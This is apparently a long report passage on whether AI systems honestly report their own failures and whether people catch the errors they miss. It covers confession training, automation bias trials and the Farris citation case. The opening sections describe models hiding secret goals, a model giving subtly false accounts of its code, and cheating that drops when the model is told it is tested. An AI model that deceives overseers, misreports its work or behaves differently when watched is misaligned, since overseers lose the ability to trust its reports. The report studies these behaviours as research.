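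This was one small run, and it concerned reasoning rather than confessions, but it supports OpenAI's decision to keep the two rewards separate. It also suggests how that separation could fail. If a developer collected the failures a model confessed to and trained the model to avoid them, confessing would reduce the model's reward later, and over several rounds the model might learn to confess less. Using a confession to block an answer or send it to a human reviewer carries less of this risk because the result doesn't have to feed back into training.

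Confessions don't replace reading the model's reasoning. In an early comparison by Barak and colleagues, monitors that had the model's confession often did worse than monitors that had its reasoning, although confessions helped in some cases. Many of the tests measured whether a hint or bias had influenced the answer, which is not quite what confessions are for. Written reasoning can also reveal problems that nobody thought to ask about, whereas a confession follows a fixed form. But confessions still worked when the model wrote no reasoning, so they could remain useful if future models' reasoning becomes harder to read.

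### Related experiments and use in products

Two other teams have published related results, though neither repeated OpenAI's experiment. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges in which it answered a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and then truthfully said whether the answer was right. They then gave the model secret goals, such as booking only American Airlines flights although these cost far more, and told it to keep them confidential. The original model denied having a secret goal every time. The retrained model nearly always admitted it, with false admissions in at most 1% of cases, but still pursued the goals as successfully as before. Because the goals were written in the model's instructions, the experiment tested whether it would admit behaviour it knew about, and provides little evidence about mistakes it does not recognise.

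Admissions can also become unreliable when a developer doesn't reward them. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) started with a small model that already reported failures and then rewarded it only for solving arithmetic puzzles. They repeated the training 20 times, changing only random elements such as the order of the puzzles. The final models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. In another test, the team changed only how the computer divided up its calculations, which affects tiny rounding errors, and the admission rate ranged from 19% to 85%.

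The same instability appeared with a meaningless habit, opening a reply with "Thanks for the question." Without a rule about when to use the phrase, some models never used it and others used it 90% of the time. When training tied the phrase to an explicit cue, 19 of 20 models still followed the rule perfectly at the end. This suggests that developers who want models to report failures reliably have to train for it directly, as OpenAI did. Deployers can't assume that a new version of a model will admit failures as often as the old one, even if the two are equally accurate.

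Released models already describe their own work, and those descriptions can be wrong. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2 on programming tasks that tempt models to cheat. After reading the model's accounts of its work, peralice at first thought that the automated grader had wrongly accused it of cheating, but then found that the accounts gave slightly different numbers from those in the code, and that the differences changed what the code did. These findings are tentative, and it isn't clear whether the model had any internal sign that its accounts were false. On one task, telling Fable 5.2 that the environment was part of a benchmark cut its cheating rate from 34% to 7%. If honest reporting also improves when a model is told it is being tested, developers will overestimate how honest its reports are in ordinary use.

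OpenAI presented confessions as a proof of concept. In January 2026, Barak and colleagues still only hoped to test them at a larger scale, and it is unclear whether any public product has adopted them since. VentureBeat suggests that a business could automatically send an answer to a human reviewer if the confession reports a broken rule or high uncertainty. The customer might never see that confession, so a coat shop could receive a warning and still send the answer without passing the warning on.

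## How well people catch errors that nobody has flagged

When a model doesn't flag an error, the error gets through unless a reader notices it. Doctors trained in AI should be better than most readers at noticing. In the summer of 2025, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested 44 such doctors in Pakistan in a randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All of them had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

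Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) alongside ordinary medical references. Half the physicians got sound recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three doctors who didn't know which group each physician was in scored the answers on the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

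| | Sound advice in all six cases | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

The second group's averages include the three cases in which its advice was sound. If all the harm came from the other three, the errors lowered the physicians' reasoning scores by about 28 points on those cases. The physicians did not have to read or follow the advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who did was probably larger.

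The trial was small, and its cases were written descriptions rather than patients. Half the advice in the second group was wrong, which is far more than a doctor would get from a good current model. All the participants had taken the course, so the results can't show whether it helped. The trial also had no group without AI, so it didn't test whether flawed advice is worse than none.

The physicians' readiness to accept flawed advice is an example of automation bias, which researchers first described in aviation, long before chatbots. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, recounts an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about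 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. Each suggestion was only a category on a standard scale, so automation bias can occur without fluent prose.

### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used seven puzzles that most people could check with a minute's thought, whereas a radiologist may have no quick way to settle a doubtful image. The puzzles came from a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

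Participants could ask a chatbot based on GPT-4o for help. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation each time. In the first experiment, with 359 participants, people without the chatbot got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with access to it got 71.0% right when it was set to give the correct answer and 31.5% when it was set to give the wrong one.

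Participants opened the chat on just over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed correct advice 93% of the time and wrong advice 80% of the time. Access to the chatbot also raised their average confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, although about half the chatbot's answers were wrong. AI advice may also make people less willing to admit that they don't know, as *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports.

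Shaw and Nave call this behaviour *cognitive surrender*: adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny in place of one's own reasoning. They contrast it with using AI like a calculator while still thinking about the problem. The term is slightly stronger than the data support. They count anyone who consulted the chatbot and gave its wrong answer as having surrendered, but some of those people may have thought about the puzzle and reached the same tempting answer on their own. The drop from 45.8% to 31.5% is firmer evidence that the chatbot misled people.

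Relying on the chatbot still improved people's accuracy overall. It was right about half the time, and people with access to it averaged about 51%, compared with 46% for people working alone. On these figures, access raises overall accuracy as long as the chatbot is right more than about 36% of the time, and real models do far better than that on most questions. So a user can be sensible to rely on a model and still be bad at catching its errors, which is a problem for any arrangement that depends on users to catch them.

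People catch fewer errors under time pressure. In a second experiment, Shaw and Nave limited some participants to 30 seconds per puzzle. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, accuracy on puzzles where the chatbot was wrong was 20% without a time limit and 12% with one.

### Why explanations often fail to expose errors

Blanchard and colleagues describe a large experiment in which adding only an explanation to an answer made people rely on the answer more, whether it was right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when they were given source links or when the explanations were visibly inconsistent.

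Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, propose a way to measure *error verifiability*, which is how well an explanation helps a reader tell whether an answer is right. A rater judges the answer without the explanation, then a rater judges it again with the explanation. The first judgement sorts the answers into four groups, shown here with what a good explanation would do in each.

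| | Rater judged correctly without the explanation | Rater judged wrongly without the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | Keep the reader's trust (TP) | Overcome a mistaken doubt (FN) |
| Answer is wrong | Keep the reader's doubt (TN) | Expose an error the reader missed (FP) |

In each group, Zhu and colleagues calculate *v*, the share of answers that the rater judges correctly with the explanation. The overall score is the plain average:

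$$v_{\text{bal}} = \tfrac{1}{4}\left(v_{\text{TP}} + v_{\text{FN}} + v_{\text{TN}} + v_{\text{FP}}\right)$$

The equal weights matter because most answers from a good model are right. If a model is right 90% of the time, a rater who accepts everything will also be right 90% of the time. That rater gets full marks on the right answers and none on the wrong ones, so the score is 0.5, no better than guessing.

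Most of the raters were language models. To test whether they were a fair substitute for people, Zhu and colleagues had 19 undergraduates judge answers to 40 competition-style maths problems. Agreement between the models and the students was about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which is usually considered moderate. The students judged 83.6% of answers correctly without the explanation and 80.9% with it. That difference is too small to show that the explanations did harm, but there is no sign that they helped.

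Training that makes models more accurate doesn't reliably make their errors easier to see. Zhu and colleagues followed one small model, Tulu 3.1, through its post-training on school arithmetic. After the model had learned from example answers, its explanations helped raters catch 72% of the errors they had missed at first. After the next stage, which trained it towards preferred answers, the figure was 60%. The researchers suspect that this stage made all the explanations more fluent, including those for wrong answers. Across seven models, the most accurate tended to have the lowest verifiability scores. Part of the reason may be that a strong model's remaining mistakes are on harder questions, and the score only roughly adjusts for difficulty.

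One remedy, making doubtful answers sound doubtful, typically brought an improvement of less than 0.02 in a study by Zhu and colleagues. They ranked answers by the model's confidence, measured in three ways, and reworded the least confident ones to express uncertainty without changing their content, varying the share from none to all. The best result usually came from rewording all the answers or none, whereas if the method worked, it should have come from rewording only the doubtful ones.

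The confidence measures identified wrong answers poorly, so the hedges appeared on right and wrong answers alike and worked much like a general warning. Better measures might give a different result. Stated confidence separated right from wrong answers well in the trivia test of DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, whereas Zhu and colleagues compared rewording methods on models with only 7 or 8 billion parameters.

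New information did help. For maths, the researchers generated several other answers to the same question and rewrote the explanation to point out where those answers disagreed with it, which raised the verifiability score by 0.02 to 0.08. This method had no consistent effect on factual questions. For those, having a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, check each claim and mark the doubtful ones in the text raised scores by 0.03 to 0.09. These gains are modest, and a company that can afford to run a stronger model on every answer might prefer to have it block or correct the wrong ones.

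### What makes people check more carefully

Rewards and immediate feedback made people better at rejecting bad advice in Shaw and Nave's third experiment. Half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned straight away whether they were right. When these participants consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they rejected its advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% in the control group. They also followed correct advice slightly more often, so they hadn't simply become more suspicious.

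Even so, wrong advice did no less damage. Participants with incentives and feedback were right 64% of the time without the chatbot and 46% of the time when it was wrong, a loss of about 19 points. The control group went from 42% to 31%, a loss of about 12. The incentives and feedback seem to have made people better at the puzzles generally, without making them much less likely to follow a wrong answer. The experiment also didn't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. Immediate feedback is hard to provide in ordinary use, because it requires someone who already knows the right answer.

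Requiring people to give a written reason for each decision can make them more selective about AI suggestions. In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) gave 129 university students eight AI suggestions for improving a proposal they had just drafted. Four were deliberately flawed, including one that cited a made-up or misapplied theory with fictitious references. Students who only had to accept or reject each suggestion accepted 65% of the flawed ones, while those who also had to justify each decision accepted 41%. Acceptance of the sound suggestions was 81% without the requirement and 86% with it. Many of the students' written reasons were superficial, however.

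Other kinds of friction have a mixed record. Tao and colleagues cite earlier work in which people used AI suggestions more critically when these arrived after a delay or only on request. But Blanchard and colleagues describe a 400-person experiment that tested a standing disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that implied the answer without stating it. Each reduced overreliance in at least some settings, but they generally didn't make people better at separating good advice from bad. Some participants grew more confident after relying on the AI when they shouldn't have. The exact prompt can matter too. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people whose prompts concerned the AI's assumptions missed significantly fewer errors than people who got "what if" prompts.

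Flagging each case looks promising in medicine. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) ran a second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, with 72 AI-trained physicians. As in the first trial, they used six cases and planted errors in the advice for three, but this time the advice came from ChatGPT-5.1. One group saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each case. Each rating averaged the judgements of three models from different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher than physicians who saw the advice alone (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

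The trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so the light's own contribution is unknown. Planted errors may also be easier for other models to spot than natural ones. If three models shared a popular misconception, the light would show green for it.

### Checking everything or only what is flagged

People who check AI outputs miss some errors, though the earlier example of a chatbot with flags assumed that the customer would spot every error in the answers she checked. In another invented example, a company's model again writes 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong, but an employee who checks them all catches 60% of the errors and misses the other 20.

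Now suppose the company adds a flag that marks 70% of the errors and 10% of the correct outputs. It marks 130 outputs, of which 35 are wrong and 95 are correct, and misses 15 errors. If the employee checks only the flagged outputs, she will miss those 15 errors however carefully she reads.

| What the employee does | Outputs to check | Errors caught | Errors that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks everything, catches 60% | 1,000 | 30 | 20 |
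| Checks flagged outputs, catches every error | 130 | 35 | 15 |
| Checks flagged outputs, catches 60% | 130 | 21 | 29 |

At one minute per output, the flag cuts the work from nearly 17 hours to a little over two. Its effect on errors depends on how the company uses the time saved. The employee has to catch about 86% of the flagged errors to match the result of checking everything. That may be realistic if she can spend five minutes on each flagged output instead of one. If the company gives her seven times as many outputs to cover, there will probably be more errors per thousand than before the flag.

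Checking only the flagged outputs lets fewer extra errors through when the employee is a poor checker. If she catches only 20% of the errors she sees, about the rate at which Shaw and Nave's unpaid participants rejected wrong advice, 40 errors pass when she checks everything and 43 pass when she checks only the flagged outputs, so the 870 extra checks catch three more errors.

Having less to check may also keep people attentive. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, compared an AI adviser that commented on every decision in a series about personal finance with one that sometimes gave no advice. People who considered themselves knowledgeable accepted more of the selective adviser's advice, apparently because weighing each recommendation against their own view was tiring. Their acceptance fell over time when the advice was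 constant. People who thought they knew little tended to accept less of the selective adviser's advice.

All the advice in that experiment was sound, so accepting more of it helped. With real advice, which is sometimes wrong, greater acceptance could do harm. A confident reader who knows that the system withholds its doubtful answers might check the rest less closely, including the 15 errors that the flag missed.

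### When the human checker has little control

These experiments bear on the promise, often used to make AI acceptable, that a person will review its output. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that such a person may be there mainly to take the blame. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, a human operator in a *moral crumple zone* absorbs the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the company behind it. In one of Elish's examples, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators took much of the blame even though a light on their control panel had led them to think a stuck-open valve was closed.

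Suppose the coat shop has an employee approve 1,000 chatbot replies in an eight-hour day. She has about 29 seconds for each, almost exactly the time limit in Shaw and Nave's second experiment. When a customer complains about the 60-day refund period, the shop can point out that she approved the reply, but the shop chose the chatbot and set her workload.

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) extended the criticism to public policy. Green examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't do the checking these policies expect of them. He also argued that promising oversight makes matters worse, because it reassures the public about a faulty system and lets the agencies and vendors behind it shift responsibility to front-line staff. He proposed that before using an algorithm, an agency should justify using one at all and produce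 evidence that the planned oversight works.

Experiments only partly support the argument by defenders of human oversight that people can check AI outputs properly if they have training, time and authority. EU law requires some of these for high-risk systems. Authority can't be enough, since every physician and puzzle-solver was free to reject the advice. Time helps, but even without a time limit, frequent users of the chatbot were right only 20% of the time when it was wrong. A 20-hour training course did not protect the physicians from planted errors, although the most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as well as the least experienced.

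The counterargument is stronger when checkers have something to compare the output with. The puzzle-solvers had only their own reasoning, and the physicians had to weigh one plausible diagnosis against another. An employee with the current refund policy on her screen only needs to notice that 60 and 30 don't match. Even half a minute may be enough for her if most replies involve a single fact she can look up.

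A deployer can test its checkers as the researchers did. The coat shop could put known errors in the employee's queue, count how many she catches, and remove the rest before they reach a customer. Telling her the results would also give her the kind of feedback that Shaw and Nave's participants had. If she catches 95 out of 100, the shop has a real safeguard and can reasonably expect her to keep up that standard. If she catches 20, most wrong replies will reach customers, and it would be hard to justify blaming her for the one that cost somebody £200.

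## United States v. Farris: the lawyer answers for the research tool

Like the employee with the refund policy on her screen, a lawyer who checks a citation has the advantage of a text to compare it with. American courts expect lawyers to make that comparison whatever software wrote the citation. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Kentucky and three other states, applied this rule to a research tool from one of the profession's best-known suppliers.

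### Two briefs written with CoCounsel

John Farris pleaded guilty in a drug-trafficking case and appealed his sentence, which the trial judge had calculated on the basis that he had a leadership role. Farris couldn't afford a lawyer, so the trial court had appointed Steven Howe to represent him at public expense. A member of Howe's staff uploaded case documents to CoCounsel, an AI product from Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, and used it to generate the first draft of the appeal brief. Howe worked on the draft for six hours and filed it on 21 October 2025, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1572* (2026). He prepared the reply brief in the same way. Thomson Reuters was the developer, Howe was both deployer and user, and Farris was the affected third party.

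The judges' first clue was the file's name, "CoCounsel Skill Results". When they read the brief closely, they found three quotations that don't appear in the cited sources. One supposedly came from the official commentary on the sentencing guidelines, and the other two from earlier Sixth Circuit decisions, *Washington* and *Anthony*. The sources were real, but the judges could find no authority with similar wording, so Howe hadn't simply mixed up his references.

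The brief also misdescribed both decisions. It presented *Washington* as reversing a leadership increase on facts like Farris's, but the court had upheld the increase. In *Anthony*, the court did overturn an increase, but on a narrow point about counting that was irrelevant to Farris, and the defendant in that case had admitted directing others. Anyone who checked only that the cited cases existed would have found nothing wrong.

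On 23 February 2026, the court ordered Howe to provide a copy of every authority he had cited and to explain who wrote the briefs, whether AI was involved and how he had checked them. Howe admitted that CoCounsel had produced the errors and that he had failed to verify its draft. He said that his office had acquired the program only in August 2025, that he was unfamiliar with it, and that he had never been disciplined in his 40-year career.

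### What the court required, and who lost what

The court's opinion of 3 April relied on lawyers' existing duties. The duties of competence and candour require lawyers to verify the citations and legal propositions they submit, and competence also requires knowing how a tool can go wrong before using it. Lawyers must also supervise their staff, and Howe had left "staff" to oversee the AI-generated work. The court added that citing real authorities did not excuse him, because the quotations were still false and the arguments misleading.

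The court removed Howe from the case and denied him his fee for the appeal, but did not fine him. It also sent the opinion to its chief judge, to consider discipline, and to the Kentucky Bar Association. Farris had chosen neither Howe nor CoCounsel and had no part in the mistake, but he had to start again with a new lawyer and new briefs, which delayed the ruling on his sentence.

Howe's choice of a professional product didn't help him. The court wrote that the risks remain "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers". A good brand may be a reason to expect fewer errors, but the duty concerns what the lawyer files, and a quotation can be false however carefully he chose the software. Howe was not in a moral crumple zone, because he had the time and the means to look up two cases.

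Thomson Reuters was not a party to the appeal, so the court did not decide whether the company owed anything to Howe or Farris, or how a lawyer and a vendor should divide a loss.

Thomson Reuters' *Responsible AI use for courts* (2026), published in January, puts ultimate responsibility for verification "exclusively with the signatory". A month after the ruling, Colbert (2026), the head of the company's CoCounsel litigation products, told lawyers much the same in *If You Can't Verify It, You Can't Sign It*. Colbert says tools built on text from the web instead of authoritative legal sources carry a structural risk of error, but that can't explain *Farris*, where the tool came from Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw.

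### Mata v. Avianca

The rule comes from *Mata v. Avianca*, in which lawyers for a passenger suing an airline cited decisions that ChatGPT had invented. In June 2023, Judge Kevin Castel of the federal court in Manhattan imposed a $5,000 penalty. He needed no law about AI, because under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs a court filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into its basis. Castel found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith, partly because they had made misleading statements to the court. *Farris* shows that a lawyer can breach the duty to verify even when the errors are subtler, the tool is specialised and the lawyer confesses promptly.

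### How many cases there are

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of such cases. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, reports that the database listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States. That total is consistent with earlier counts. Willison (2025) reported 116 cases on 25 May 2025, Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported 712 in late December, and TinyApps' *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) reported 1,545 on 4 June 2026. The database grew by just under three cases a day between May and December 2025, and by about five a day from then until October 2026.

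The entries are court and tribunal decisions, not filings or sanctions. Charlotin includes decisions that discuss AI use more than in passing and find or imply that a party relied on hallucinated material, plus a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. Many entries record only a warning. The database misses false citations that nobody noticed, that the other side spotted before the case settled, or that a judge ignored without comment. It also can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI.

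Vaquill counts 885 American entries involving people representing themselves and 587 involving lawyers. The number involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Most don't identify the tool, but of the 117 that do, about half mention ChatGPT or a GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 name a product sold to lawyers. These figures don't show which kind of tool is safer, since they depend on how many lawyers use each one and how often courts ask which tool was used.

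### How often legal research tools are wrong

The Sixth Circuit supported its warning about trusted brands by citing *Hallucination-Free* (Magesh et al., 2025), a Stanford-led study of AI research tools from Thomson Reuters and its main competitor, LexisNexis. Vendors had advertised these tools as largely free of hallucinations because the tools retrieve legal documents and base their answers on them, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The tools gave false or wrongly sourced answers between 17% and 33% of the time, less often than GPT-4 did on its own. LawNext's *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024) reports that Lexis+ AI was accurate on 65% of questions and hallucinated on 17%, while Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research was accurate on 42% and hallucinated on 33%.

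According to Practice Source, Thomson Reuters replied that its internal tests showed about 90% accuracy for the way customers use the product. Part of the gap may exist because some of the Stanford questions contained false premises meant to trip the tools up. The tests date from 2024. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) points out that they did not cover the CoCounsel release of August 2025, so they don't show how reliable Howe's tool was.

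A newer test, Vals AI's *VLAIR* from October 2025, put 200 research questions to lawyers and to four AI products. The lawyers averaged 71% accuracy and the products between 79% and 81%, with ordinary ChatGPT at 80%, according to figures reprinted by Xira. But Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted that the market leaders were absent, so the results don't cover Westlaw or Lexis.

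*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested the leading tools on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance law in different states. Westlaw's survey tool was right 58% of the time and Lexis+ AI 64%. Answering "yes" to every question would have scored 50%. A tool the researchers had helped to develop scored 83%. Comparing the law of fifty states is harder than most research, and Westlaw's tool accepted only 300 characters of instructions. The official answer key also contained errors. The researchers corrected for these in their own tool's score, which rose to 92%, but not in the commercial tools' scores, which may therefore be too low.

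Retrieval systems built by researchers also vary widely. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) tested eight combinations of search method and language model on European data protection law and a national civil code. Depending on the combination, between 8% and 48% of answers contained at least one claim that the reference material didn't support. The study used GPT-5 and older models, so current products may do better.

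Retrieval makes invented cases less likely, but the remaining errors can be harder to see. A public defender quoted in *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) described asking the Westlaw and Lexis assistants about Missouri's insanity defence and getting a plausible answer that cited a real case, but the case did not say what the assistant claimed. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that tests should score whether each cited authority supports the claim it is cited for. By that standard, Howe's citation of *Washington* was as bad as citing an invented case.

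### Whether sanctions have changed behaviour

Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, hoped in 2023 that the publicity around *Mata* would "inoculate" lawyers against similar mistakes, but two years later he called that hope naive. The database's growth seems to support his later view, but it doesn't prove that lawyers haven't become more careful. If ten times as many lawyers use AI and each makes half as many mistakes as before, there will still be five times as many cases. New entries came faster in 2026 than in 2025, but the pace has held steady during 2026. This may be because lawyers are learning, or because judges have stopped writing about every incident.

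The tools have not clearly solved the problem either. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave 92 legal drafting tasks to eight successive default models from free ChatGPT. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case didn't exist or its name didn't match the reference. The hallucination rate fell from around 25% for early models to 1.23% for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones, which take longer to check.

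Judges have raised the penalties because they think the early ones failed to deter lawyers. By Vaquill's count, the median penalty in American cases involving lawyers is still only $3,000, but the largest is over $110,000. Reddick's *6th Circuit Court of Appeals Issues Six-Figure Sanctions for Three AI-Hallucinated Appeals* reports that the Sixth Circuit itself has imposed sanctions of over $100,000 on two lawyers for citing hallucinated cases. Incidents still occur. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* describes a lawyer who gave New Mexico's highest court police testimony that ChatGPT had made up.

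A fine deters someone who knows they are taking a risk, but Howe apparently didn't think he was taking one when he filed his brief 28 months after *Mata*. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn found the same misunderstanding in many of the 114 American cases involving lawyers that she examined, up to October 2025. About 90% of the firms in those cases had 25 lawyers or fewer, and half were solo practices. Small firms make up much of the profession, so this doesn't prove that their lawyers are more careless, but they have fewer colleagues to catch a mistake. The threat of professional discipline also doesn't deter people without a lawyer, such as the user in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*.

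Sanctions may influence what lawyers do after someone catches an error more than what they do before. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming. Such candour saves the court time, but only after the false citation has been filed.

### Checks that don't depend on one lawyer

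Opposing lawyers have good reason to look for false citations, but they may rely on the same kind of tool. In June 2026, a judge removed lawyers on both sides of a case over their use of AI (Amir, 2026, *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI*).

Some courts have added verification rules. Florida's Supreme Court amended its rules in May 2026 to require filings to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). The Fifth Circuit, which decided *Fletcher*, considered but declined to adopt a certification rule for AI. Most of the 17 judges, lawyers and technologists whom Thomson Reuters interviewed for its January report also saw no need for sweeping new rules, since existing duties already cover AI.

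A certificate could remind someone like Howe to check, but it relies on a promise from a lawyer who has already broken one. The Sixth Circuit demanded more when it ordered Howe to provide a copy of every authority he had cited. A lawyer who has to attach each case must at least find it, and a judge's clerk can then search the copy for the quotation.

Automatic citation checkers can do some of this work before filing. Liu and colleagues took excerpts from real appeal briefs, planted errors in half of them and added some misstatements of holdings that language models had produced. GPT-5, with access to legal and web searches, found 84% of the errors. It caught 95% of the altered quotations and 83% of the misrepresented holdings, the two kinds of error in Howe's briefs. But only 41% of the passages it flagged contained errors. Claude Code, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.8, was right about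 76% of the passages it flagged but found only 63% of the errors.

A lawyer with a short brief can probably put up with false alarms at that rate. They would be more common in ordinary use, where far fewer than half of all passages contain an error. Many arise because the free case-law database the checkers searched is incomplete. When a correct citation was missing from the database, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged it as false 66% of the time and GPT-5 did so 25% of the time. Canada has a free national database, and a tribunal there has written that checking whether a case exists takes only a simple search. Liu and colleagues argue that American courts can't assume checking is that easy for people without a subscription to Westlaw or Lexis.

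Legal databases also try to stop false citations from spreading. When Castel attached one of the invented decisions, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, to the *Mata* ruling as a warning, Westlaw and Lexis at first published its text with working links, some of which led to other fake cases. They soon replaced the text with an image. Both now put an editor's note above any decision that discusses suspected hallucinations and try to remove the links from the false citations. The UNC Law Library found that by 5 June 2026, Lexis had such notes on 889 cases and Westlaw on 797. Only one other court has cited *Varghese*, when it disciplined another lawyer. The notes protect later researchers, but they appear only after a judge has found the error.

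Thomson Reuters, CoCounsel's developer, could check for false quotations before Howe's brief reached the court, because it owns a database that holds the decisions CoCounsel misquoted. A coat shop's chatbot provider, by contrast, has never seen the shop's refund policy. In a statement from May 2025, five months before Howe filed, Thomson Reuters (2025) reported that Quick Check, a Westlaw tool, had identified all the erroneous quotations in another lawyer's sanctioned brief. It isn't clear whether Howe's subscription included Quick Check. In February 2026, the company added a Verify function to CoCounsel, which sets the claims in a research report beside the relevant source passages.

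### The proposal to make vendors liable

*When the Tool Breaks* (Austin Litle, Morris and Das, 2026) objects that Howe lost his fee and Farris lost his lawyer, while Thomson Reuters did not even have to appear. It proposes an *Architectural Defect Doctrine*, which would hold legal AI vendors strictly liable for a defective design. A design would be defective if it relied on probabilistic text generation for high-stakes legal research when a feasible alternative would never fabricate anything.

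They support vendor liability with three legal theories. The first is that legal AI tools are products, like the mass-produced flight charts that American courts have treated as products because pilots rely on them. The second is that a vendor's advertising about reliability is an express warranty, a promise that becomes part of the sale and that small print can't cancel. The third is failure to warn, which applies when a vendor knows its error rates and still markets the tool as reliable.

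The lawyer would still bear part of the loss. Vendors could argue that a lawyer's failure to check is a *superseding cause*, a later event that breaks the link between the defect and the harm. Austin Litle and colleagues would treat that failure as *comparative fault*, which only reduces what the vendor owes. If a client lost $20,000 and a court put 70% of the blame on the lawyer, the vendor would pay $6,000.

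The strongest reply is that lawyers can check a citation quickly and have sworn to do so. Howe spent six hours on the draft, and opening *Washington* would have taken him minutes. He could see that he was citing it for a particular holding, and only he had promised the court that the citation was sound. If a vendor had to insure every filing against lawyers who skip this step, careful lawyers would pay for the mistakes of careless ones, and the small practices that gain most from the tools might no longer afford them.

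This is a good reason to hold Howe responsible, but a weaker one for excusing the vendor entirely. Checking one citation takes little effort, but the vendor can check quotations for all its customers at once, against texts it already holds. Comparative fault would give both a reason to check, but it would also lead to litigation over how to divide the blame for what may be a small loss.

The requirement of an alternative that never fabricates is harder to meet. A traditional search engine doesn't invent quotations, but a court may not accept it as an alternative design for the same product because it doesn't write briefs. Software that blocks any quotation it can't find in the source is a more realistic comparison. It would have stopped the three false quotations, but not the claim that *Washington* had reversed the increase, because checking that claim requires a judgement about what the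 decision means.

The other two theories depend on what the vendor told its customers. Thomson Reuters said in the May 2025 statement that no AI system is entirely free from possible inaccuracies, which would help it against a claim that it gave no warning. Thomson Reuters (2026) made a bolder claim that August, announcing that every output of the new CoCounsel "remains grounded in verified, traceable legal authority". A lawyer who finds an invented quotation in that version would have a better argument for breach of warranty than Howe, who bought the earlier one.

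Austin Litle and colleagues predict a verdict against a vendor on facts like these within five years. The kind of loss may be an obstacle, because American courts generally don't allow strict liability claims for purely financial harm, such as the fee Howe lost. Farris lost time on his appeal, which is hard to value in money. He also bought nothing from Thomson Reuters, so a claim based on its promises to customers would be difficult for him.

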